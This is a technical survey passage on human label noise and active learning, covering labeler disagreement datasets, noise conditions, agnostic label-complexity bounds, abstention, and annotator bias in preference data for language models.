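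Each image in CIFAR-100N has one label chosen from 100 categories, and 40.2% of these labels are wrong. Workers first chose one of 20 broader groups, and 25.6% of those choices were wrong. Some of the labels counted as wrong correctly describe something in the image. For example, a photograph of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but many people called it "man". The picture is clear, but the task allows only one answer. Distance from the boundary between fish and people wouldn't predict this disagreement.

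### Repeated labels for text

In natural language inference, a labeler reads a short context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a collection of 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples from three existing datasets.

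Two of the three parts of ChaosNLI, with 3,113 examples in total, are of little use for estimating how common disagreement is, because Nie and colleagues chose examples on which only three of the five original labelers had agreed. The third part is the complete development set of αNLI, 1,532 examples in which the labeler picks the more plausible of two explanations. On most of these examples, people either nearly all agree or are highly uncertain.

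Some of the splits come from the meaning of the text. One context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty people called the statement definitely correct and fifty chose "neither". More labels can't settle this example, because its label margin is already near zero after a hundred. In other cases, the few original labels were misleading. Three of five original labelers accepted that a woman wearing headphones was listening to music, but 93 of 100 new ones chose "neither". With the new labels, the majority label changed for 11% of the αNLI examples and for 25% and 32% of the examples in the other two parts.

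ChaosNLI also measures slips fairly directly. To check their workers, Nie and colleagues mixed in examples on which more than 95% of 50 earlier labelers had agreed. About 40% of the workers on the two inference datasets failed an entry test of five such examples, and the researchers later blocked another 14% for low accuracy. Even after practice, the remaining workers labeled only about 92% of these easy examples correctly, although the program corrected them after every mistake. If all of these errors came from guessing randomly among the three labels, the lapse rate would be about 12%. Some probably came from misunderstanding the task, so 12% is better read as an upper estimate.

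Careless work can also look like ambiguity. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, asked workers to judge 1,000 Amazon reviews that an earlier method had flagged as possibly mislabeled. Under the earlier study's procedure, workers rejected the original label of 430 reviews without agreeing on a replacement. When the researchers added checks against fraudulent work, that number fell to 153 for the same set of reviews, and a standard measure of agreement (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees) rose from 0.01 to 0.56. An analyst who saw only the first set of votes would have placed hundreds of reviews near the boundary, although the boundary had little to do with the disagreement.

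### What vote shares say about ρ

If 70 of 100 people choose one of two labels, the natural estimate of the label margin is 0.4. The distribution of such estimates over a dataset approximates P(m(x) ≤ t), the quantity in Tsybakov's condition, although each estimate averages over different people and so may not describe any one of them. An estimate of ρ would be useful because the number of labels a learner needs depends heavily on it.

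ρ can't be calculated from the published figures. For CIFAR-10N, the share of unanimous images is only a crude summary of the vote shares, and three votes per image are too few to distinguish a margin of 0.1 from one of 0.5. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues plot the distribution of the votes' entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and largest when the votes split evenly. For the αNLI examples, this distribution is roughly U-shaped, with peaks at low and high entropy.

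Entropy barely changes near an even split, so a wide range of margins falls into a narrow band at the top of the entropy range. A 65 to 35 split, with a margin of 0.3, already has 93% of the maximum entropy. If margins were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to ρ = 1, the top 7% of the entropy range would contain 30% of the examples. Evenly spread margins would therefore produce a peak at the high end, so a U-shape need not mean that there is a large group of near coin flips, which would count against the premise. The peak is harder to reconcile with Massart's condition and a flip rate well below one half.

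When the true split on an item is even, chance typically moves the estimated margin by about 0.1 with 100 votes, and by about 0.14 with the 51 votes per image in CIFAR-10H. Resolving a margin of 0.01 would take on the order of 10,000 people per item. Vote shares can show how many inputs have margins below 0.2 or 0.3, which is useful for planning. But ρ describes what happens as the margin goes to zero, so with any realistic labeling budget, a claim about ρ for human labelers is an extrapolation.

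### Human noise and simulated noise

Researchers usually test learning methods by adding artificial label errors to clean datasets. Uniform noise gives each item the same chance of a wrong label, and class-dependent noise lets that chance depend on the true category. In the human data, the chance of error depends on the individual input. Neither kind of noise includes this dependence, so results obtained with them may not apply to people.

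Chong and colleagues compared these artificial errors with human ones on tweets in which experts, and later crowd workers, had labeled each word's part of speech. They replaced up to 20% of the expert labels with either artificial errors or the crowd workers' actual wrong answers, and trained a language model on each version. Accuracy on clean test data stayed high with artificial errors but fell steadily as the share of human errors grew. Accuracy on test data with the same human errors appeared to improve, because the model was learning to reproduce them.

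Human errors follow patterns in the text. When errors recur on one kind of input, the learner treats them as part of the rule, whereas uniform errors largely cancel out.

The results for images are more mixed, with noise that depends on the input sometimes harder to handle than other noise and sometimes easier. On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that an ordinary training method was 4 to 9 percentage points less accurate with human noise than with class-dependent noise of the same average pattern, though one method designed for noisy labels did slightly better with the human noise. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary method's gap was only about 1 point. Gu and colleagues simulated errors that depend on the input and found them harder than random errors in tasks with two labels but easier in tasks with many.

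To make simulated labeling errors more realistic, Gu and colleagues trained ten imperfect classifiers and used their predictions as labels. They compared these labels with the human labels in CIFAR-10H, after raising the share of wrong human labels to match the simulated error rates. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions of answers are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

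| Error rate | Uniform noise | Class-dependent noise | Classifier raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| 21.7% | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| 52.4% | 0.787 | 0.766 | 0.742 |

The classifiers come closest to people at every level, but only by a small margin. At an error rate of 13%, the distance would be 0.26 if the simulated and human errors never coincided, and the classifiers reduce it by less than a third. Their mistakes depend on the image, as people's do, but are mostly not the ones people make.

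Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, take an approach closer to the blurred percept. They degrade each image with fog, blur, low contrast or another corruption, at three levels of severity, and four models label the result. As in the analysis of shifted inputs, the labeler labels something other than the original input. They report that this noise is closer to CIFAR-10H than the 2021 simulation is. Mild frost, for example, gives a distance from CIFAR-10H of 0.133, compared with 0.180 for the simulation at a similar noise level.

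The comparison may use different reference labels for the two kinds of noise. The distances that Islam and colleagues give for the 2021 simulation are identical to those Gu and colleagues computed against human labels with extra errors, but Islam and colleagues describe the reference for their own noise only as CIFAR-10H. The distances for their own noise also closely track the noise rate (0.133 at 10%, 0.227 at 19% and 0.507 at 49%), as one would expect if the reference were the original human labels, which are about 95% correct. Labels with no errors would then have a distance of only about 0.05 and would count as more human than any of these. The result shows that mild corruption produces a small amount of noise, as people do, but it is weak evidence that the errors fall on the same images as people's errors.

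The corruption benchmark shows more convincingly that the kind of noise can matter as much as the amount. When nearly half the labels were wrong, a method called Co-Teaching reached 66% accuracy under the 2021 simulation but only 43 to 45% under two corruptions with similar noise rates. Co-Teaching treats labels that are hard for a network to fit as probable errors, but a heavily corrupted image of a bird can look so much like a frog that the wrong label "frog" is easy to fit.

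### Errors on inputs a model finds easy

A selective sampler requests labels where its own model is uncertain and has no information about which inputs people find hard. The premise therefore helps only to the extent that the inputs that are hard for the model are also hard for the labelers.

The examples that people disagree on overlap in part with those that models get wrong. Nie and colleagues found that language models were almost always right on examples with high human agreement and barely better than guessing where agreement was low. Part of that gap comes from scoring models against the majority label. When people split 50 to 50, that label is close to a coin flip, and no model could predict it reliably. But the near-perfect accuracy on high-agreement examples shows that examples people agree on tend to be easy for models too.

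Many individual labeling errors do not fall near the boundary. Chong and colleagues looked for mislabeled items by ranking a dataset by a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. This ranking outperformed earlier methods by 9 to 36 percentage points on a combined measure of precision and recall. It could not have worked unless many wrong labels were on inputs where the model was confident of a different answer. One such input was a film review that called the content "pretty horrible" but was labeled "positive".

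The same study shows why the ranking misses other errors. Nearly all artificial errors had high losses, which set them apart from the correct labels. Human errors had losses across the whole range, many as low as those of correct labels. Some of these low-loss errors are on inputs where the model is also uncertain. On others, the model has learned the same mistake and confidently predicts the wrong label. A sampler that queries only where it is uncertain would avoid most slips on easy inputs, since it never requests those labels, but it would also skip the inputs where it had already learned a labeler's mistake.

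Image classifiers' uncertainty about a given picture also differs from people's. When Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned the VGG network on the usual single label per image, its predictions had a cross-entropy of 0.54 with people's answers, compared with 0.34 after training on the full distribution of answers for each image. Selective samplers normally collect one label per input, the kind of data that produced the poorer match. The claim that harder inputs get noisier labels holds reasonably well for inputs that people find hard, but selective samplers rely on it for inputs that are hard for the model, where it is less dependable.

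## What active learning keeps when nothing is assumed about the noise

Human labelers also make errors on inputs far from the boundary, so the first premise of the argument holds only in part. The second premise is that the learner's class contains the right rule, and nobody can check this before collecting labels. The agnostic setting assumes neither premise. Let ν be the lowest error rate of any rule in the class, measured against the labeler's answers. The learner has to find a rule with an error rate of at most ν + ε for any kind of noise.

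ν reflects both the labeler's noise and the inability of the class to match the correct labels. Suppose a labeler never errs and answers "positive" exactly when an input lies between 0.3 and 0.6, while the learner considers only thresholds. With inputs uniform on [0, 1], a threshold at 0.3 is wrong on everything above 0.6, or 40% of inputs. A threshold at 1, which calls everything negative, is wrong on 30%. No threshold does better, so ν is 0.3 even though every label is correct.

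Binary search fails on this problem. It gets a positive label at 0.5 and a negative label at 0.25, converges to 0.3, and ends with an excess error of 0.1 that more labels can't reduce. Near 0.3, where it requests labels, the rule that classifies everything as negative is wrong about half the time. Balcan and colleagues say the main difficulty of the agnostic setting is that a rule that does badly on the queried inputs may still be the best overall.

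### How A² avoids discarding the best rule

The A² algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with every rule in the class as a candidate.
2. Draw random inputs from the region where at least two candidates disagree, and query their labels.
3. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound on each candidate's error rate in that region.
4. Drop every candidate whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.
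5. If the region of disagreement has shrunk by at least half, begin a new round with fresh labels. Otherwise, add more labels to the current batch and return to step 3.
6. Stop when the size of the region, multiplied by the gap between the smallest upper bound and the smallest lower bound, is at most ε. Return the candidate with the smallest upper bound.

All candidates give the same answers outside the region of disagreement, so they make the same mistakes there. These mistakes don't affect which candidate is best, so A² doesn't need to count them. For some classes, it can find a nearly optimal rule with fewer labels than it would take to estimate that rule's error rate to the same precision.

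In the example with the perfect labeler, the error rate has two local minima, one at a threshold of 0.3 and a lower one at 1. As long as A² keeps candidate thresholds near both, those candidates disagree on most inputs between 0.3 and 1, so A² keeps sampling that whole range. Three-sevenths of the labels there are positive, so about 130 labels are enough for a simple majority to favor the lower minimum 95% of the time. Once A² rules out the thresholds near 0.3, the sampling region shrinks toward 1 and the search becomes fast.

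Balcan and colleagues also prove that choosing queries does little harm in A², which needs at most about twice as many labels as a passive learner that relies on the same confidence bounds. That passive learner is a weak baseline, however, because with the standard bound they use, it needs nearly 12 million random labels to learn a threshold to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

For thresholds, they also prove that the number of labels grows only about as fast as log(1/ε) if ν is below ε/16. With ε = 0.01, that allows about one wrong label in 1,600. Halfspaces through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, have a similar guarantee if ν is below ε/(16√d), or one wrong label in 16,000 when d is 100. The people who labeled CIFAR-10H were wrong almost 5% of the time. Human labels can be accurate enough for the exponential saving in labels only if the target error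 ε is very large, unless the noise has some helpful structure.

When ν exceeds ε, A² needs about ν²/ε² labels to learn a threshold, ignoring logarithms. It still progresses quickly in the early rounds, but stalls once the region of disagreement has shrunk to about ν, because the wrong labels could then all lie inside that region and make the labels there look random. In their lecture notes, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz accordingly limit the exponential improvement to targets proportional to the best error rate. With ν = 0.05, a learner can quickly reach an excess error of roughly 0.05, but each further halving of ε may take four times as many labels.

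### The lower bound

No other algorithm can avoid this slowdown in the worst case. In 2006, Matti Kääriäinen proved that any active learner may need on the order of ν²/ε² labels. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes his bound in terms of the number of coin tosses needed to decide whether heads is more likely than tails.

Suppose two rules disagree on a region containing a share 2ν of the inputs, and both are always right elsewhere. Inside the region, each answer is "positive" with probability either 1/2 + ε/(2ν) or 1/2 − ε/(2ν), and the learner isn't told which. The better rule then has an error rate of ν − ε and the other has ν + ε. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the region holds 20% of the inputs, the probability of a positive answer there is 55% or 45%, and the error rates are 9% and 11%.

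Only answers from inside the region help the learner decide. Telling the two coins apart takes a number of tosses proportional to (ν/ε)². Here, a learner with about 270 answers from inside the region identifies the better rule 95% of the time. A learner that gets labels for randomly drawn points needs about 1,340, because four out of five points fall outside the region.

For a class with VC dimension d, the bound grows to about ν²d/ε². The same argument applies if the region has d separate patches, each with its own coin, because learning which way one coin is biased gives no information about the others.

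One of the two rules in this construction can be the Bayes classifier, so the bound doesn't depend on misspecification. It also holds if the coin is replaced by a labeler who always gives the same answer at the same point, but whose answers alternate between "positive" and "negative" in extremely thin stripes, with positive stripes covering 55% of the region. A learner that can't predict where the stripes lie can't distinguish these answers from the coin's. The first premise then holds, since every label margin is 1, but the second fails and the learner needs as many labels as before.

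The decision-tree paper sets the allowed excess error as a fraction of the best error rate, ν, instead of a fixed amount. Its learner must find a decision stump, a rule that tests a single feature, with an error rate of at most (1 + ε)ν. Any active learner needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² labels for this, where δ is the allowed failure probability. The two bounds agree, because for an excess error of εν, ν²/(εν)² equals 1/ε². Getting within 10% of the best error rate can therefore take on the order of 100 labels whether that rate is 20% or 2%.

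### Why choosing queries always helps a little

Passive learning under the same conditions takes about νd/ε² labels when ν is well above ε. This is larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1/ν, which leaves room for active learning to use fewer labels. In the case of two rules, the factor arises because rules with error rates near ν can disagree on at most about 2ν of the inputs, so most random labels don't help to compare them.

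With many rules, each pair may disagree in a different place, so the regions of disagreement can together cover nearly all inputs even if each one is small. Earlier general bounds included an extra factor to account for this, usually the disagreement coefficient. For narrow intervals, the coefficient can be as large as about 1/ν at the relevant scale, which cancels the saving.

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, removed the extra factor from the leading term, the part of the bound that dominates as ε shrinks. For every class with a finite VC dimension, the leading term for the best active learner is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to ν. Up to constants, and leaving out the dependence on δ, the leading terms are

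passive: νd/ε²

active: ν²d/ε².

*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the new method as adaptively isolating "variance regions", the parts of the input space where comparisons between rules are most uncertain. The paper uses a related idea for passive learning under Tsybakov noise and removes a logarithmic factor that had separated the upper and lower bounds for twenty years.

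The table gives the leading terms divided by d.

| Best error rate ν | Target excess error ε | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 3,000 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 500 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The ratio depends only on ν, so unlike the exponential saving for thresholds, it doesn't improve as the target gets smaller. For a task with two labels and a class that contained a perfect rule, the saving would be roughly sixfold at CIFAR-10N's error rate of about 18% and roughly twentyfold at CIFAR-10H's 5%. A class without such a rule has a higher ν and a smaller saving.

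A better hypothesis class can matter more than better queries. In the example with positive inputs between 0.3 and 0.6, replacing thresholds with intervals reduces ν from 0.3 to zero. If the learner knows the interval is at least 0.3 wide, it can find a positive example in a few queries and then locate both ends by binary search.

Hanneke's theorem shows that every class benefits from active learning even when no rule fits the labels perfectly, a question researchers had worked on for two decades. It does not guarantee a benefit at every target, because the leading term counts only some of the labels needed. Learning an unrestricted interval takes about 1/ε labels even without noise, so the full bound for intervals is at least that large. With ν = ε = 0.01, the active leading term is 1, but the learner still needs about 100 labels, as many as the passive term. With ν = 0.1 and the same ε,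 these 100 labels double the active total but leave most of the saving.

A² is also computationally impractical as written, because it keeps track of every remaining rule, which is impossible for most large classes. In 2007, Dasgupta, Daniel Hsu and Claire Monteleoni proposed an approach that *Activized Learning* (2011) credits with setting a new standard for simplicity. When an input arrives, the learner trains one rule that must label it positive and another that must label it negative. If one rule has a much higher error rate on the labels so far, the learner infers the other rule's label without querying. Otherwise it queries the label. This method needs two training runs per input instead of a list of every remaining rule, but finding the rule with the fewest errors can also be intractable, as it is for halfspaces in general.

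The setting also makes more assumptions than its name implies. Balcan and colleagues allow any mechanism to produce the errors, but they require each input-label pair to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The fourth and fifth premises therefore still apply, as does the third if the user wants correct labels.

### Regression methods with the wrong model

A poor hypothesis class increases ν for A² and Hanneke's learner but doesn't invalidate their guarantees. Methods that estimate the label probability, such as SAGE, depend more on the choice of class, because they can safely skip a query only if the class contains the true function.

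For the labeler who applies a threshold of 0.3 and is right 80% of the time everywhere, the fitted straight line crosses zero at about 0.34. At x = 0.31, the line gives −0.05, or a 47.5% chance of "positive", while the true chance is 80%. If the learner keeps this line and queries only where its confidence interval includes zero, it will label this input negative and stop querying it once the interval's half-width falls below 0.05. The interval measures uncertainty about which line fits best, so it keeps shrinking even though no line matches the true probabilities.

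The resulting rule is wrong on about 4% of inputs, with an excess error of about 0.025. A passive learner that fitted the same line would make the same mistake, but it would keep receiving labels for inputs between 0.3 and 0.34, which the selective learner has stopped collecting. Anyone who checked those labels could notice the problem.

A function class that fits the labeler slightly imperfectly may add little or no error. Suppose some function in the class is always within ζ of the labeler's true average answer, on the scale from −1 to +1. It can predict the less probable label only where the label margin is at most ζ, so its excess error is at most ζ·P(m(x) ≤ ζ). With ζ = 0.05, and Tsybakov's condition with c = 1 and ρ = 1, the excess error is at most 0.0025. Under Massart noise with a smallest margin above ζ, it is zero.

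The harder task is to recognize that function without knowing where the misfit lies. Its squared distance from the true answers may add up to ζ²N over N queries, so a cautious learner has to keep every function whose squared distance from its estimate is of that order. In a linear model with d features, if the queries are spread evenly over d perpendicular directions, each direction gets N/d of them. The confidence width then can't fall below about

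√(ζ²N / (N/d)) = ζ√d,

however many labels the learner collects. With 100 features and ζ = 0.05, this is 0.5, far above the average label margin of about 0.08 for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, so the learner would query nearly every input. A model that is accurate to within 5 percentage points in every direction that matters may be good enough for prediction and still useless for deciding what to skip. (On the scale used here, 0.05 is in fact only 2.5 percentage points of label probability.)

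Importance weighting is a more general safeguard. The learner queries each input with some probability p and counts the answer 1/p times, so an input with a 10% chance of being queried counts ten times if it is queried. The weighted error counts are then right on average for every rule in the class, whether or not any of them fits the labeler. But very small values of p make the estimates unstable, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the count.

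*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) introduces an algorithm, Active Cover, that sets these probabilities as low as it safely can within the region of disagreement and never queries outside it. In experiments on a wide range of datasets, agnostic active learners usually outperformed passive learning, but the size of the gain depended on how carefully the researchers had tuned the algorithms' settings. This is encouraging evidence that the methods work on data that no simple noise model describes, but weaker evidence about savings in a new project, where tuning would itself take labels. The experiments also took the labeler's answers from datasets that already had labels, so the learner's choices could not affect the answers.

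### Letting the learner abstain

The lower bound relies on inputs where the labeler is nearly guessing and the learner must still predict a label. It no longer applies in the same way if the learner may answer "don't know" on some inputs for a penalty of 1/2 − γ, where γ > 0 is small. This is slightly less than the expected penalty for a random guess, which is wrong half the time.

On an input with label margin m, the more probable label is wrong with probability (1 − m)/2. The penalty for abstaining exceeds that probability by m/2 − γ, so abstaining is at least as good as giving the label whenever m is at most 2γ. The learner therefore has to determine the better label only where the margin exceeds 2γ, as if the labeler's noise satisfied a Massart condition, and each comparison takes on the order of 1/γ² answers, whatever the target ε is.

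In the two-coin example, the label margin in the disputed region is 0.1. With γ = 0.05, a learner that abstains on the whole region incurs a loss of 0.45 per input on 20% of inputs, or 0.09 overall. This equals the better rule's error rate, and the learner does not need to determine which rule is better.

*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) presents an algorithm whose label complexity grows only as a power of log(1/ε), without assuming that noisy inputs are rare. It needs exponentially fewer labels than learners that may not abstain. The algorithm abstains only on inputs where the label probability is close to 1/2, so it can't score well by refusing easy inputs. This prevents the noise-seeking behavior that Balcan and colleagues warned about. Because the method estimates label probabilities, the same concern about a wrong model applies, and the paper offers an extension to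 address it.

The saving depends on the actual penalty for abstaining. When inputs are uniform and the labeler's label margin equals the distance to the threshold, a learner with γ = 0.05 abstains on everything within 0.1 of the threshold, or 20% of inputs. Reducing γ to 0.005 lowers that share to 2% but multiplies the 1/γ² term by 100.

If the application requires an answer on every input, the learner can guess at random instead of abstaining. This adds 2γ² to the excess error, or 0.005 at γ = 0.05. To keep the addition below a target ε, γ has to shrink in proportion to √ε. The number of labels then grows as 1/ε, the same rate as for κ = 2 without abstention, so the exponential saving is lost.

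Sending the uncertain inputs to a person doesn't work well with this labeler either. In a stream of 10,000 inputs, γ = 0.05 would mean about 2,000 referrals on top of the labels used for training. On those inputs, the labeler gives the more probable answer only 52.5% of the time on average, barely better than chance.

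## Systematic bias and disagreement between labelers

The argument's third premise is that a labeler's usual answer is correct. The guarantees discussed so far don't test this premise, because all of them, including the agnostic ones, measure error against the labeler's own answers.

### A labeler with the wrong threshold

Suppose a teacher grades essays whose scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Essays that score at least 0.50 deserve to pass, but the teacher always uses a cutoff of 0.55. Every noise condition holds and the problem is well-specified, so binary search gets within 0.01 of the teacher's cutoff after about 7 labels. The learned rule wrongly fails about 5% of all essays.

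Random labeling leads to the same rule, so selective sampling doesn't cause the error. But the bias makes selective sampling less useful. Lowering the excess error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 900 more random labels or three more chosen ones, yet it lowers the upper bound on the true error only from 0.06 to 0.051. Selective sampling saves more labels as the target excess error shrinks, but the saving stops mattering once that target is well below the bias.

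Testing on held-out labels doesn't reveal the problem if the same teacher supplies them, because the learned rule would score 100% and the correct rule 95%. An accurate second grader could reveal it, but would need to grade about 59 random essays for a 95% chance of getting one between 0.50 and 0.55. If the essay were chosen to be just under 0.55, one would be enough, because the learned rule fails it and the accurate grader passes it.

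### Two groups with different thresholds

Suppose that some labelers pass essays at 0.4 and above, others pass essays at 0.6 and above, and each query goes to a random labeler. Even if nobody makes a mistake, they agree only on essays below 0.4 or above 0.6. The label for an essay in between depends on who receives the query.

If 60% of people use 0.4, η is 0.6 throughout the disputed stretch, and Massart's condition holds with β = 0.4. If the groups are equally large, η is exactly 1/2 on a fifth of all inputs. Tsybakov's condition then fails for every exponent, as it does whenever labelers split evenly over a patch of inputs.

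| Share using 0.4 | Label margin in the disputed stretch | Answers needed to find the majority, about 1/m² | Excess error of choosing 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

The last row is not as bad as the failed condition suggests. With an even split, every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 has the lowest possible error rate, and plain binary search always ends on one of them. Which one it finds depends on who happened to answer first. In the other rows, the learner uses its labels to find out which threshold the majority holds, then adopts it, though the minority considers that threshold wrong on a fifth of all essays. Excess error does not include this disagreement, because it is already part of the Bayes classifier's error rate.

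An even split between labelers requires more queries in a stream. The true average answer on the disputed inputs is zero, so a valid confidence interval never excludes zero, and SAGE queries every one of those inputs. That comes to about 2,000 queries in a stream of 10,000 inputs and 2 million in a stream of 10 million.

If the learner can record who answered and choose whom to ask, the noise disappears. Each group is perfectly consistent, so two binary searches, each using about 7 labels, can locate both thresholds to within 0.01, though they can't determine which threshold is right.

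### Estimating each labeler's errors

The standard method for using labelers' identities is a statistical model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, credit it with separating a labeler's systematic bias from random error. In its usual form, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority label on each item as its provisional true label.
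2. For each labeler, estimate how often they give each answer when the true label is positive, and how often when it is negative.
3. Use those rates to recompute the probability of each item's true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 gives reliable people more weight. If both labels are equally common, one person who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time, because the one person's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the five people's combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The separate rates in step 2 also show which people lean toward one label.

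The method can correct only biases that people don't share. If everyone uses 0.55, nobody disagrees, and the model estimates that nobody errs. Even without a shared bias, the votes alone can't determine the true labels, because swapping all of them, along with each labeler's error rates, fits the data equally well. Starting from the majority vote resolves this ambiguity by assuming that people are mostly right, which is the third premise.

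The majority vote of crowd workers can often be wrong. In the part-of-speech data that Chong and colleagues used, it differed from the experts' labels 20.46% of the time, probably in part because the experts knew tagging conventions that the workers didn't.

Labelers can also agree by chance. Eyal Beigman and Beata Beigman Klebanov studied annotation noise that is concentrated in hard cases. In the simplest version, labelers always agree on easy items and toss a fair coin on hard ones. Two labelers then disagree on half of the hard items and agree by chance on the other half. If they disagree on 10% of all items, they agree by chance on another 10%, and discarding the disagreements leaves those labels in place. Five labelers all agree by chance on only one hard item in sixteen. But if labelers share a bias toward the wrong answer, adding more of them makes that answer look more certain.

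### Errors in test sets

Researchers usually treat the labels in a benchmark's test set as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used a model's predictions to flag labels that looked improbable. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, or each of a sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it.

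The workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for sketches. These rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged labels.

Workers agreed on a single replacement label for 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in the ImageNet validation set, or about half. For another 597, they accepted both the original label and the model's alternative, so these count as errors only because the format allowed a single label. They reached no majority on 598 and rejected both labels on the remaining 293.

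The checks on text were unreliable. When Chong and colleagues added safeguards, the number of confirmed errors fell from 725 to 541 for the movie reviews and from 732 to 510 for the Amazon reviews. By the same arithmetic, the estimated error rate falls from 2.9% to 2.2% for the movie reviews and from 3.9% to 2.7% for the Amazon reviews.

Northcutt and colleagues describe the confirmed label noise as mainly systematic mislabeling, which larger networks reproduced more than smaller ones did. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the smaller ResNet-18 outperforms ResNet-50 if mislabeled examples become 6% more prevalent. Someone who saw only the original labels would still choose ResNet-50. In the agnostic setting, a richer class of rules lowers the best achievable error rate ν, but some of that improvement can come from fitting the labelers' mistakes.

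### Errors and other readings

Collecting more labels can show whether a disagreement is due to chance in who answered, but it can't always resolve the disagreement. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski (2019) collected judgments from 50 crowd workers on each of nearly 500 natural language inference examples and concluded that the disagreements couldn't be dismissed as noise. Their workers answered on a slider, which helps to separate two explanations. The answers form one cluster if everyone has the same reading and expresses it imprecisely, but can form two if people read the sentence in two ways.

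In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 inference examples and explain each label they chose in one sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether all the explanations, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

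One example shows how this separates a mistake from a defensible reading. The text said that newspaper preprints, a kind of advertising insert, might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators judged the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the statement as true, but all four annotators later rejected the explanation for that label. Another marked it as false because the text gave a price in cents. That annotator later withdrew the answer, but two colleagues still accepted it.

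| Labels counted | Different labels across 500 examples | Average per example | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by someone who gave them | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most of the other annotators | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The agreement measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. The annotators themselves judged about 15% of the different labels to be errors, but many examples still had more than one acceptable answer. Agreement rises partly because validation removes labels that people reject. The examples also came from a set selected for disagreement, so the averages would be lower for ordinary text. Annotators saw their colleagues' reasons before judging their own, so a withdrawn label might reflect persuasion as well as a mistake.

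Chew and colleagues used these data to estimate where errors come from. They first counted any departure from the consensus label as an error and modeled the log-odds of an error. The standard deviation of these log-odds was 0.74 between examples, 0.30 between labelers and 0.22 between labeling rounds. An example one standard deviation harder than average roughly doubles the odds of an error, while a labeler one standard deviation worse raises them by about a third. Ambiguous examples had nine times the odds of an error. This figure is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves.

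The pattern reversed when they counted only labels that people had rejected themselves. The standard deviation between examples fell to 0.05, and the standard deviation between labelers rose to 1.19, though the second figure is rough because there were only four labelers. Still, whether the example or the person appears to cause most errors depends on how errors are defined, and a label probability η(x) doesn't specify the definition.

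### Preference labels for language models

Developers train language models on human preference labels. To produce a label, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The pair is the input, and the choice is a binary label.

The rate at which people agree doesn't show how they err. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, higher than the 60 to 75% it cites for comparison. If everyone errs independently and equally often on every pair, 80% agreement implies an error rate of about 11%. But people who make no random errors and split evenly on 40% of the pairs would also agree 80% of the time. Collecting more labels per pair and taking the majority would work well in the first case but wouldn't settle the disputed pairs in the second.

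Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, studied MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. They preferred responses with formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain ones about as often. A longer answer is sometimes better, so the 73% doesn't measure bias alone.

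Ferrara and colleagues also prove that the votes can't supply one. In their model, annotator k prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂ + θₖ(δ₁ − δ₂)).

Here r is a response's true quality, δ is 1 if the response has a given attribute (such as being long) and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is the annotator's bias toward that attribute. The logistic function σ converts the total to a probability. Adding a constant c to the quality of every long response and subtracting c from every annotator's bias leaves every probability unchanged. If the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the votes therefore determine how much more one annotator favors length than another, but not how much they all favor it. The same problem arises with the teacher who uses 0.55.

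In a test with 60 simulated annotators who favored responses signed with certain names, the estimated individual biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or higher. Ordinary training on their labels raised one small model's probability of using a woman-coded name from 0.50 to 0.96, while the corrected method kept it at about 0.55. The correction worked because Ferrara and colleagues tied the final rate to that of the starting model, which they had made nearly balanced. On MultiPref, the same method removed about half of the extra length that ordinary training produced, but nobody knows whether half is the right amount.

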